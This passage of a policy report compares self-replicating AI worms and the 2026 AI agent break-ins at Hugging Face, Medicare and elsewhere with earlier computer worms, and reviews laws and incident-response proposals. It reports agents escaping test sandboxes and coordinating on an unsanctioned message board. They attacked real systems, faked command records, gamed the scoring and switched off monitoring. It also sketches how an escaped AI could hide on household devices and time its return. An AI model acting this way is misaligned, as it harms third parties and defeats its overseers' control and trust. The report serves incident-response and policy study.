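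Monitoring should also help, because moving a model leaves a much larger trace than moving Slammer did. Stanciuc notes that internet providers could look for large files passing between devices that do not normally communicate. The Toronto worm was easy to detect in other ways, such as its use of the same login details on one machine after another.

Some security specialists thought the alarm was overdone. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said of the Palisade study that malware had been copying itself for decades. He said that doing it with a locally run language model was new, and that "no one has done this in the wild, as far as I know". Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about runaway AI.

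The results may also understate the threat in some ways. The Toronto researchers deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, a restraint that a criminal would have no reason to adopt, and they used an older, fairly small model. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures sooner. Building such a worm still takes technical expertise, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers, expects the cost of each further attack to fall almost to zero once someone has launched the worm.

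### Worms that people write with AI's help

GovAI's risk estimates concern the simpler danger that people could use AI to write an ordinary worm like WannaCry. The finished worm would not need to contain any AI. GovAI conducted its survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, and each wave had 17 to 21 respondents, a mix of cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records.

They considered a world in which AI helps 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an "elite exploit", which works on widely used software, needs no action from the user and gives the attacker extensive control. By default, they were to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

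Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI's own model, which counts only the first major worm, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

GovAI says to treat these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. The respondents had read an early version of its report before they answered, so the similarity between their estimates and GovAI's is only weak evidence that the figures are right. The respondents disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to release a worm and what moderately skilled hackers could do.

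The median expert thought AI would reach the 25% threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster chose 2029. GovAI now considers both dates conservative. It ran the survey between July 2025 and January 2026, when the best models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits for them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write sophisticated exploits by itself. GovAI still thought the threshold had not been met, because nobody had publicly released a version without strong safeguards.

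That reason is now much weaker. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's newer open-weight model could also write complete exploits. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an American government testing centre also rated the model highly for cyber capabilities. It is still uncertain whether the model would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit.

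The survey also asked about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before an open-weight release. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was enough. In practice, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had about five months before Anthropic published its findings on GLM-5.3. They found more than 10,000 flaws, though each one still needed a patch.

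### Systems that spread unprompted

These experiments all tested whether an AI system could spread when somebody wanted it to, but none measured how often one would try without being asked. For example, the Fudan agent that arranged to restart itself was following an instruction to avoid being killed.

The Toronto worm came a little closer to acting on its own. It rewrote its own code several times, sometimes to get around security controls on the test machines, although nobody had told it to. It could not reach the barriers that the researchers had put around the network. The worm was still pursuing the goal they had given it, so the episode shows that a worm may use unexpected methods, but it is little evidence of whether an ordinary agent would decide to become a worm.

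An unprompted escape would also be harder for some models than for others. A commercial model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer's servers, a step that the Palisade experiment skipped. An open-weight model could download another copy of itself. Either kind of model would also have to start attacking computers without being asked to. OpenAI's agents did that in July 2026, when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They coordinated the break-in on a message board that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) call "unsanctioned" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

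## How authorities responded to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a break-in by AI agents that did not copy themselves. The models behind it ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the number of agents grew because OpenAI launched more of them. The agents put small control programs on Hugging Face's machines, but these only ran commands they were sent. The response is still worth comparing with the response to a worm, because Hugging Face had to deal with the attack before anyone knew who was behind it. Neither company connected the attack with OpenAI until a week after it ended.

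### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a sandbox, a sealed environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists several earlier signs that the sandbox was failing. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network. Staff traced the probing to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

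A week later the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the server that supplied their software packages. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on it. The responders rebuilt the server and reported a flaw to its maker. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The people leading incident response did not know about the message board at that point, although some of their colleagues did. Important findings also failed to reach the right people during the Morris worm outbreak, but that worm spread across hundreds of separately run networks, whereas OpenAI's warnings all arose inside one company.

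### How the companies connected their investigations

Between 11 and 13 July, agents used login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers. They also copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

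Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. It removed the attackers, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company said that AI agents had carried out the attack but that it did not know which model they used.

Its staff first tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code and the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

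On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its network, where agents were breaking into more of its research systems. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

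OpenAI staff did not at first connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

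Governments took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. Attribution was much faster in the Hugging Face case because the developer had records of the attack and came forward. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name by itself, but a criminal or intelligence agency behind such an attack would not have helped.

In its first announcement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on its own network, but OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face published its disclosure. OpenAI now says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. An alert might not have prevented the break-in, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

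OpenAI had blocked the test by the end of 20 July but took longer to withdraw the research model. It reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI did all of this on systems it managed itself. The Conficker group, by contrast, had to persuade more than 100 registries to help and never had authority over the infected machines.

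### The technical post-mortem

Technical coordination closely followed the pattern of earlier responses to worms. On 21 July, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, relayed Hugging Face's account in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). Six days later, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed. The meeting that reviewed the Morris worm took place six days after the worm's release.

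The evidence was much harder to analyse than a worm, because there was no single program to take apart. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their team (Wijk and colleagues) worked from about 1,300 very long records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

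The investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had made it look, on a small scale, as if it had run a different command.

OpenAI and Hugging Face had both concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. However, the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained an answer, which it did not do. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. If so, hiding the answers better would not have prevented it.

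The investigation was only partly independent. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. They said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting decisions.

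Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's investigation, so the most detailed account of how OpenAI handled the warnings is its own. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

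### Break-ins that took months to surface

Other developers then found similar cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It says it has notified everyone affected.

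All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

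Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. It later decided that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. METR has agreed to investigate these cases too, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff.

In June an OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It is unclear how much of the delay came from OpenAI failing to notice the breach and how much from it failing to report it.

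Most worms were noticed quickly because their copying overloaded machines and networks. An agent that breaks into a few places may leave the victim little to notice, so the best evidence is often in the developer's records. The victim may therefore depend on the developer to look for the break-in and admit to it. Stuxnet is the closest parallel among the worms, since it also went unnoticed for a long time.

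### Who has to report a break-in

American law did little to make developers report such break-ins. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had not defined what counts as an AI incident or decided who should investigate one. In early August, the White House had shown companies a framework for overseeing advanced models, but it had no procedure for public reports of real-world incidents caused by unreleased models.

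California, Illinois and New York have laws on the most powerful AI models. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien concluded that the attack probably fell below these laws' reporting thresholds. Even a required report would contain little more than a summary.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty may not cover the research model that carried out most of the breach. Reporting rules written mainly for products may miss models that only a company's own staff use, and those models are the most likely to run without the usual safeguards.

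Published counts of the incidents differ. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. California's attorney general has referred to "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The counts may cover different things, and without a common definition nobody can tell from them whether break-ins are becoming more frequent.

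The history of computer worms suggests that a reporting duty could take a long time to establish. The United States did not order a general reporting duty for critical infrastructure until 2022, nineteen years after the Slammer worm.

### A developer that can be sued

On 3 August Schneier, a security specialist, asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which a jury convicted Robert Morris. He saw little difference between the cases because both involved an experiment that escaped.

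Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI told its agents to attack test targets, and neither its own report nor the outside investigation suggests that anyone at the company wanted them to attack Hugging Face. This difference in intent would make a criminal case difficult.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the Hugging Face hack and filed a civil lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He argues that this makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from the risky practices.

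California's argument depends on what OpenAI knew about the danger, so the state apparently does not have to show that anyone meant to break into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own report supports that claim by describing the warnings in May and June. Bonta also cites OpenAI's later admission that agents working inside the company had switched off monitoring.

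OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to the detailed reports it had published since the incident. If such reports become evidence against the companies that write them, other developers may publish less. That is an argument for making reporting compulsory, so that companies don't gain an advantage by staying silent.

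Alabama may also be investigating, but the evidence is weak because it comes from an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

Probably the clearest difference from the worm outbreaks is that a court order could affect what OpenAI does next, because the company has a known address and is still developing new models. Courts could do much less after most worm outbreaks, because the people who wrote the worms were unknown or out of reach, like the six Russian officers whom American prosecutors charged over NotPetya and other attacks.

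### Bills to audit, approve or ban models

Members of Congress made proposals within two days of OpenAI's announcement. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. A White House official said that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation.

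The power to order a shutdown would have made little difference in July. OpenAI began stopping the test within hours of the alert on 19 July, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. The delay was in detecting the attack, and officials could not have ordered a shutdown before they knew about it. Audits might have helped more if they had covered the research systems as well as finished products.

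Before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. The agency has the expertise, but it lost control of EternalBlue, the exploit later used in WannaCry and NotPetya.

Later proposals went further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers three major ones, none of which had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes a September bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of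 advanced systems.

Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act fits the Hugging Face case best. Approval before release would not have covered a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The liability rule would also avoid the question of intent that makes a criminal case difficult.

Worms led to laws against releasing harmful code, but not to licences for developing software that might get loose. One likely reason is that a student could write a worm on an ordinary computer, so there was nobody obvious to license. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI models, which makes licensing more practical. Governments also find it politically easier to restrict a company's models than their own intelligence agencies' tools. But a licence would not control copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

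### Reactions between states

OpenAI made its announcement on the second day of the first full meeting of the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on cyber security. Delegates spent much of 20 and 21 July discussing threats, but many had probably written their statements before they could have known that OpenAI was involved. It is unclear whether any government raised the incident that week.

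Two organisations that had helped to contain worms spoke at the meeting after the announcement, but neither mentioned it, according to the UN transcript. ICANN, which had coordinated the blocking of Conficker's addresses, described its work against the misuse of domain names. FIRST, the forum for response teams, asked states to keep cooperation between those teams "non-politicized". China asked that week for norms on the security risks of the most advanced AI models. Such norms would cover an incident like this one, though China may not have had it in mind.

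Governments had other places to discuss the subject. All 193 UN members took part in a new dialogue on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The dialogue ended the day before OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet. Brookings also lists sharing information about incidents among the topics at another meeting that summer, in which France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt.

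The UN's eleven voluntary norms do not fit the break-ins well. Under them, governments should not knowingly allow internationally wrongful acts from their territory, but there is no sign that American officials knew about the agents beforehand. The norms also encourage people to report software flaws, which OpenAI did. None of them covers what a government should do when a company in its country accidentally breaks into computers in another country.

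The Medicare breach is the harder case because an American company's agent entered an Australian government system. Australia could complain directly to OpenAI, so it had less reason to confront Washington. It is planning a domestic crackdown on AI, and South Korea also turned to domestic measures after Slammer.

Schneier thought the attack on Hugging Face would have caused an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. He may be right, since American officials would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident, even if the technical facts were the same. After Stuxnet, governments friendly with the suspected attackers kept quiet even though the worm had reached their countries. The break-ins of 2026 have not yet shown how rival governments would react.

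## Whether the response-team model would hold against an adaptive AI outbreak

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them. An adaptive worm uses an AI model to work out a separate way into each machine. Once it had spread to other people's computers, no one would have OpenAI's power to stop it, and response teams would have to deal with it. Since 1988 they have handled outbreaks by collecting reports, finding what the cases have in common and sending everyone the same fix. That method depends on conditions that usually held for ordinary worms, and an adaptive worm would undermine some of them much more than others.

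### Seeing that separate reports describe one outbreak

In 1989, small errors in analysts' descriptions of the WANK worm hid the fact that they were all studying the same worm. Even accurate descriptions of an adaptive worm would differ, because it might enter one victim's system by guessing a password and another's through a flaw in a web application.

Captured code would also help less than usual. University of Toronto researchers built a worm that could rewrite its own code after taking over a machine, so they did not trust its logs. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* explains that they checked each machine separately for running copies and administrator access. They could do this because they owned all 33 machines and knew which flaws they had planted. A response team would not own the infected machines or know their flaws in advance.

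Behaviour is a more promising clue. Copies of the Toronto worm reported back through unusual network ports and added their own remote-login keys to one machine after another. A response team could search for these signs even if the break-ins had nothing else in common, but a criminal's version could delete logs and imitate normal traffic. Finding the model's files on a machine would be weak evidence of infection, because many people download open-weight models for ordinary work.

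*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for connecting such reports. Two incidents would count as related if they shared a cause and happened within about 30 days of each other if they involved the same model or software component, 60 if people were using AI in the same way, and 90 if different models behaved alike. Officials would then add up the harm from all the related incidents.

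Those limits would suit an outbreak that spreads over a few weeks but would miss copies that lay dormant for four months and then restarted. Gomez and colleagues also conclude that a single company can reliably spot only a shared component. Someone has to compare reports from many companies to see the other patterns, and no central body yet receives those reports.

### Fixes and warnings

A patch would still block any attack that used the flaw it removes. But a machine is safe from an adaptive worm only when its owner has closed every hole the worm can find. Suppose each machine starts with *k* holes and owners fix a share *p* of all holes, independently of one another. The share of machines with no holes left is then

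p^k

If owners fix 80% of the holes, 80% of the machines that had one hole are safe, but only 51% of those that had three. The real figure for machines with three holes would probably be higher, because someone who fixes one hole is more likely to fix the others.

Some security holes can't be fixed with a patch. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that, averaged over the machines, the worm succeeded in 55% of attempts on general weaknesses, such as default passwords and badly configured services, and 52% of attempts on catalogued flaws in particular products. A response team can tell people to look for general weaknesses, but each owner has to find their own.

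Response teams' warnings could also help the worm. In the Toronto tests, with only a single document of public instructions, the worm took full control in 28 of 40 attempts on two of the newly published flaws. The researchers expect that such a worm could use new flaws within hours of publication. Response teams have always published what they learn, because administrators need it to protect their machines. The teams could release a patch first and hold back the details, but a skilled attacker can often find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one.

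Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to patch in hours and expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Patching that fast is a lot to ask, since most owners had not patched their machines nearly two weeks after Code Red.

### Finding something to block

Unlike Conficker, the Toronto worm had no web address to block, but it depended on machines with a suitable graphics chip to run its model. Only five of the 33 test machines counted as having one. In a real network built that way, if defenders disconnected all five, the remaining copies could not plan new attacks. Defenders would need to find every one, because a copy that lost access to the model on one machine could switch to another.

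A more powerful worm might again have a central point where it could be stopped. The Toronto researchers deliberately kept their worm from using stolen access to commercial AI services or rented cloud computers. A worm that used them could run on a much better model, but it would depend on companies that could cancel the stolen credentials. It would be most dangerous if it could switch between commercial models and its own.

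### Days instead of seconds

People have much more time to act against an adaptive worm, at least for now. The Toronto worm spread from one machine to about 20 in seven days, which is

log₂ 20.4 ≈ 4.4 doublings

or one every 1.6 days. Slammer doubled in about six seconds, roughly 23,000 times as fast. In the four days or so that FIRST needed to summarise the Melissa outbreak, a worm that doubled every 1.6 days would grow nearly sixfold, which is bad but leaves something to save.

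The doubling time of 1.6 days is a poor forecast, though, because the Toronto worm spread at a roughly steady rate at first. Doubling every 1.6 days would produce more than 400,000 infected machines in a month, while the early pace of a little over three a day would produce about 100.

A test on 33 machines cannot show which figure is closer. The undefended network and the shared pool of chips probably made the worm spread faster than it would elsewhere. But its copies also soon ran out of easy targets, and on the internet they could keep finding new ones. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* predicts that better chips and more efficient models will make such worms faster.

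The gap is so wide that even a large error would leave some time. If a real worm spread a hundred times as fast, it would double every 23 minutes, about as often as Code Red did. Defenders still had most of a working day to respond to Code Red.

### Talking without being overheard

Some members of the Conficker group feared that the worm's author was reading their mailing list. An adaptive worm that reached a responder's computer might read the list itself. The Toronto worm already used login details from one machine to enter others. Encryption protects messages in transit, but not on a computer the worm controls.

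A runaway AI could also use public announcements to time its return. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that hides pieces of its model on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that emergency restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the system.

This is speculative, since no experiment described so far has tested whether an AI worm would read defenders' messages and change its plans. Gruetzemacher's example would also take far more planning than the Toronto worm showed. But the precautions are familiar and take little effort. Responders can agree on telephone numbers in advance and keep a few computers off the affected networks. The review of the Morris worm recommended a bank of telephone lines for much the same reason.

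### Reaching the people who know

Response teams have no regular way to see AI developers' records. Gomez and colleagues found that developers do not send their internal incident data to any public system. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, relies on volunteers to submit cases, and most of its entries appear weeks or months after the event. The OECD's monitor is faster but works from news articles. Entries rarely identify the model version, which Gomez and colleagues compare to knowing that a medicine caused harm but not which batch it came from.

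Better access to developers would have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Such access would help much less with a worm running on an open-weight model, because the model's developer would not see the copies. Response teams would most need to reach internet providers and cloud companies, which might notice customers' chips running at odd hours.

Governments would not need a treaty to arrange this within their own borders. A law like South Korea's on sharing traffic data could cover companies that rent out graphics chips, though it would not cover chips in people's homes.

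### Sharing with rivals

FIRST's suspensions of Chinese and Russian members show that politics can interrupt technical cooperation, and an adaptive worm would strain that cooperation further. To explain how such a worm behaved, a government might have to reveal what its own AI systems could do, or which of its laboratories the worm had entered. It would therefore have more reason to withhold that information than to withhold a captured copy of Slammer.

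China is preparing for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to responding to emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025. China also classes AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters. Its officials may therefore recognise an outbreak sooner and know whom to call within China. These domestic plans give little indication of whether they would also call Washington.

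This is probably the condition response teams can do least about. They can change how they analyse worms and can buy more telephones, but they cannot lift sanctions. Gruetzemacher concedes that no single country could manage a major cross-border incident without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

### Reasons to think the model would hold

Response teams would have some advantages against an AI worm that they lacked against earlier worms, because a capable model needs much better hardware than Slammer or Conficker did. Cloud companies own large numbers of the necessary chips and can disconnect a customer whose machines are attacking others. If the worm needed a data centre, disconnecting those machines might well stop it.

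The Toronto model needed only one graphics chip. The registries that blocked Conficker's addresses had a complete list of them, but no such list exists for computers with a suitable chip. Somani and colleagues want governments to track computing resources, which could help contain an outbreak in data centres. Smaller machines would still be available to it, and Anthropic's experiment with television boxes suggests that the scarcity of suitable chips may not protect people forever.

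Defenders can use AI too, and they can start before an outbreak. The Toronto researchers suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses in an organisation's own network. That would work best against the ordinary mistakes that made the test worm successful.

Even so, NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that attackers can tolerate mistakes. An attacker's agent that crashes a hospital computer can move on to another, whereas a defender's agent that crashes one has caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

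Gruetzemacher discusses a RAND researcher's idea for an AI system that would hunt runaway AI across other people's machines. The risk would be greater with such a system. He thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Defenders could then have two systems to contain. The laws that stopped the Conficker group from sending out a cure would also be an obstacle.

The best evidence for the existing model comes from real attacks. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026) and that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). If that remains true, organisations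 mainly need to follow the advice response teams have given for decades.

Many owners neglect basic security. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that far too many serious incidents still happen because "the fundamentals are not in place", as quoted in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Even a small minority of careless owners is enough for a worm to cause harm, as Slammer did from about 75,000 machines.

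The NCSC's assessment covered attacks that people carried out with AI's help, so it does not show how organisations would cope with a worm. It also soon became dated. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Two OpenAI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in.

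That test also had limits. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that the institute switched off the models' safeguards and that nobody was defending the network. Both models are also commercial, so a worm would have to steal one before it could carry it. Good practice therefore probably still stops most attacks by the models that a worm could use today. Its safety margin will shrink if open-weight models become as capable as these two.

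### Proposals to extend the model

Several groups have proposed AI emergency arrangements that go beyond the present response teams. The proposals differ most in how much detail they give about who has the power to act.

| Proposal | Who would act | Trigger | Authority | Need for a binding agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness (Somani and colleagues) | AI developers, with support from governments | Still to define | Developers' control of their own systems; national law for compulsory measures | None for most steps |
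| International escalation criteria (Gomez and colleagues) | Whoever assesses the incident; a central body for patterns | Loss of control, severe harm or spread across borders, among others | None specified | None to use the criteria; one to make governments follow them |
| Incident management (Gruetzemacher) | Automatic systems for accidents; officials for hostile AI | Preset limits, or damage comparable to the cost of acting | Mostly new emergency powers | One for any guaranteed shutdown across borders |
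| Compulsory reporting | Developers or victims | A legal definition, often involving harm | National or EU law | One to make governments pass reports to each other |

Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. Their most immediate recommendations are for developers, who they say should write clear procedures, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that work quickly. They also say governments should protect employees who report problems and consider making incident reports compulsory.

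These steps fit the OpenAI case well, because important warnings did not reach the people leading the response. They would help less with a worm on other people's computers. Somani and colleagues acknowledge that firewalls, malware detection and other ordinary defences may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of many resources before anyone notices.

It is also unclear what powers governments would use. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found that the US government's AI Action Plan left questions about implementation and authority unanswered. RAND runs exercises in which participants play the senior officials who would recommend an American response to an AI crisis. These exercises can reveal which powers the US government lacks before an emergency, but they don't test the powers of other governments.

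The escalation criteria from Gomez and colleagues are the most precise about when to act. An assessor works through a flowchart that ends in international escalation, an alert or no action. Three conditions lead to escalation at once, even if nobody has yet suffered harm:

- An AI system has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody has confirmed that they are contained.
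- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.

An escaped adaptive worm would meet the last condition immediately. This is better than waiting for damage, since a worm is easiest to contain while it is small. But the condition is too broad if read literally. The developer of an open-weight model can never shut down other people's copies, so a minor fraud that used one would also qualify. Gomez and colleagues elsewhere describe the condition as a system that has "evaded the control" of its developer. That wording is too narrow, because a worm that someone builds from a freely downloaded model has not evaded its developer's control.

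The flowchart could also stop too early. Its first step is to determine whether AI helped cause the incident, and victims of an adaptive worm might see only a series of ordinary break-ins. Cases with uncertain evidence stay open, but the process would end if responders mistakenly felt sure that AI played no part.

For incidents short of an emergency, an alert may be more useful, because it would warn other developers that a safeguard had failed and might fail for them too. If OpenAI had sent one after its own warning in late June, other companies might have checked their test networks sooner. Sending alerts doesn't require a treaty. A shared duty to escalate is different, and Gomez and colleagues leave open which institution would receive the call and what it could order.

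Gruetzemacher is more specific about what to shut down. He divides measures into three classes by severity. The mildest affect no more than one data centre, the next include closing cloud regions and cutting network connections, and the most severe include turning off power. For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers that would act at preset limits, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices collapse. Against a hostile system, officials would authorise each step, and the most severe measures would need approval at the highest political level.

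Responders should use a measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. By that rule, most worm outbreaks would justify only the mildest class of measures. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, and shutting down a large country's networks for several days could easily cost more. The mild measures include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, which response teams and companies already do. Gruetzemacher's proposal therefore adds most to existing practice in disasters much larger than any worm has caused.

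The framework would also have trouble with a worm spread thinly over household devices. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this problem, noting that the middle class of measures assumes officials can reach the infrastructure the system needs. Closing a cloud region would not affect a worm running on a television box. The framework also leaves out detection, which caused the most delay in the Hugging Face case.

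Circuit breakers inside one company or country need no international agreement, but governments that want to rely on a coordinated shutdown across several countries have to agree to it beforehand. Without an agreement, one government could still ask another for help during a crisis, but the shutdown might cost the other country billions of dollars, and that country's officials would have only just seen the evidence for it.

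Compulsory reporting would require much less, and some of it already exists. *The Loss of Control Playbook* lists California's Senate Bill 53 and a bill in the US Senate, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, among recent legal texts connected with loss of control. The difficulty lies in what triggers a report. According to Gomez and colleagues in April 2026, California generally counted a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it caused death or injury, with an exception for a model that deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depended mostly on harm.

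A worm that quietly copied itself to a million machines might meet neither test. Conficker did little visible damage during the months when its author could have done the most with it. Unauthorised copying would be a better trigger, regardless of the harm that followed.

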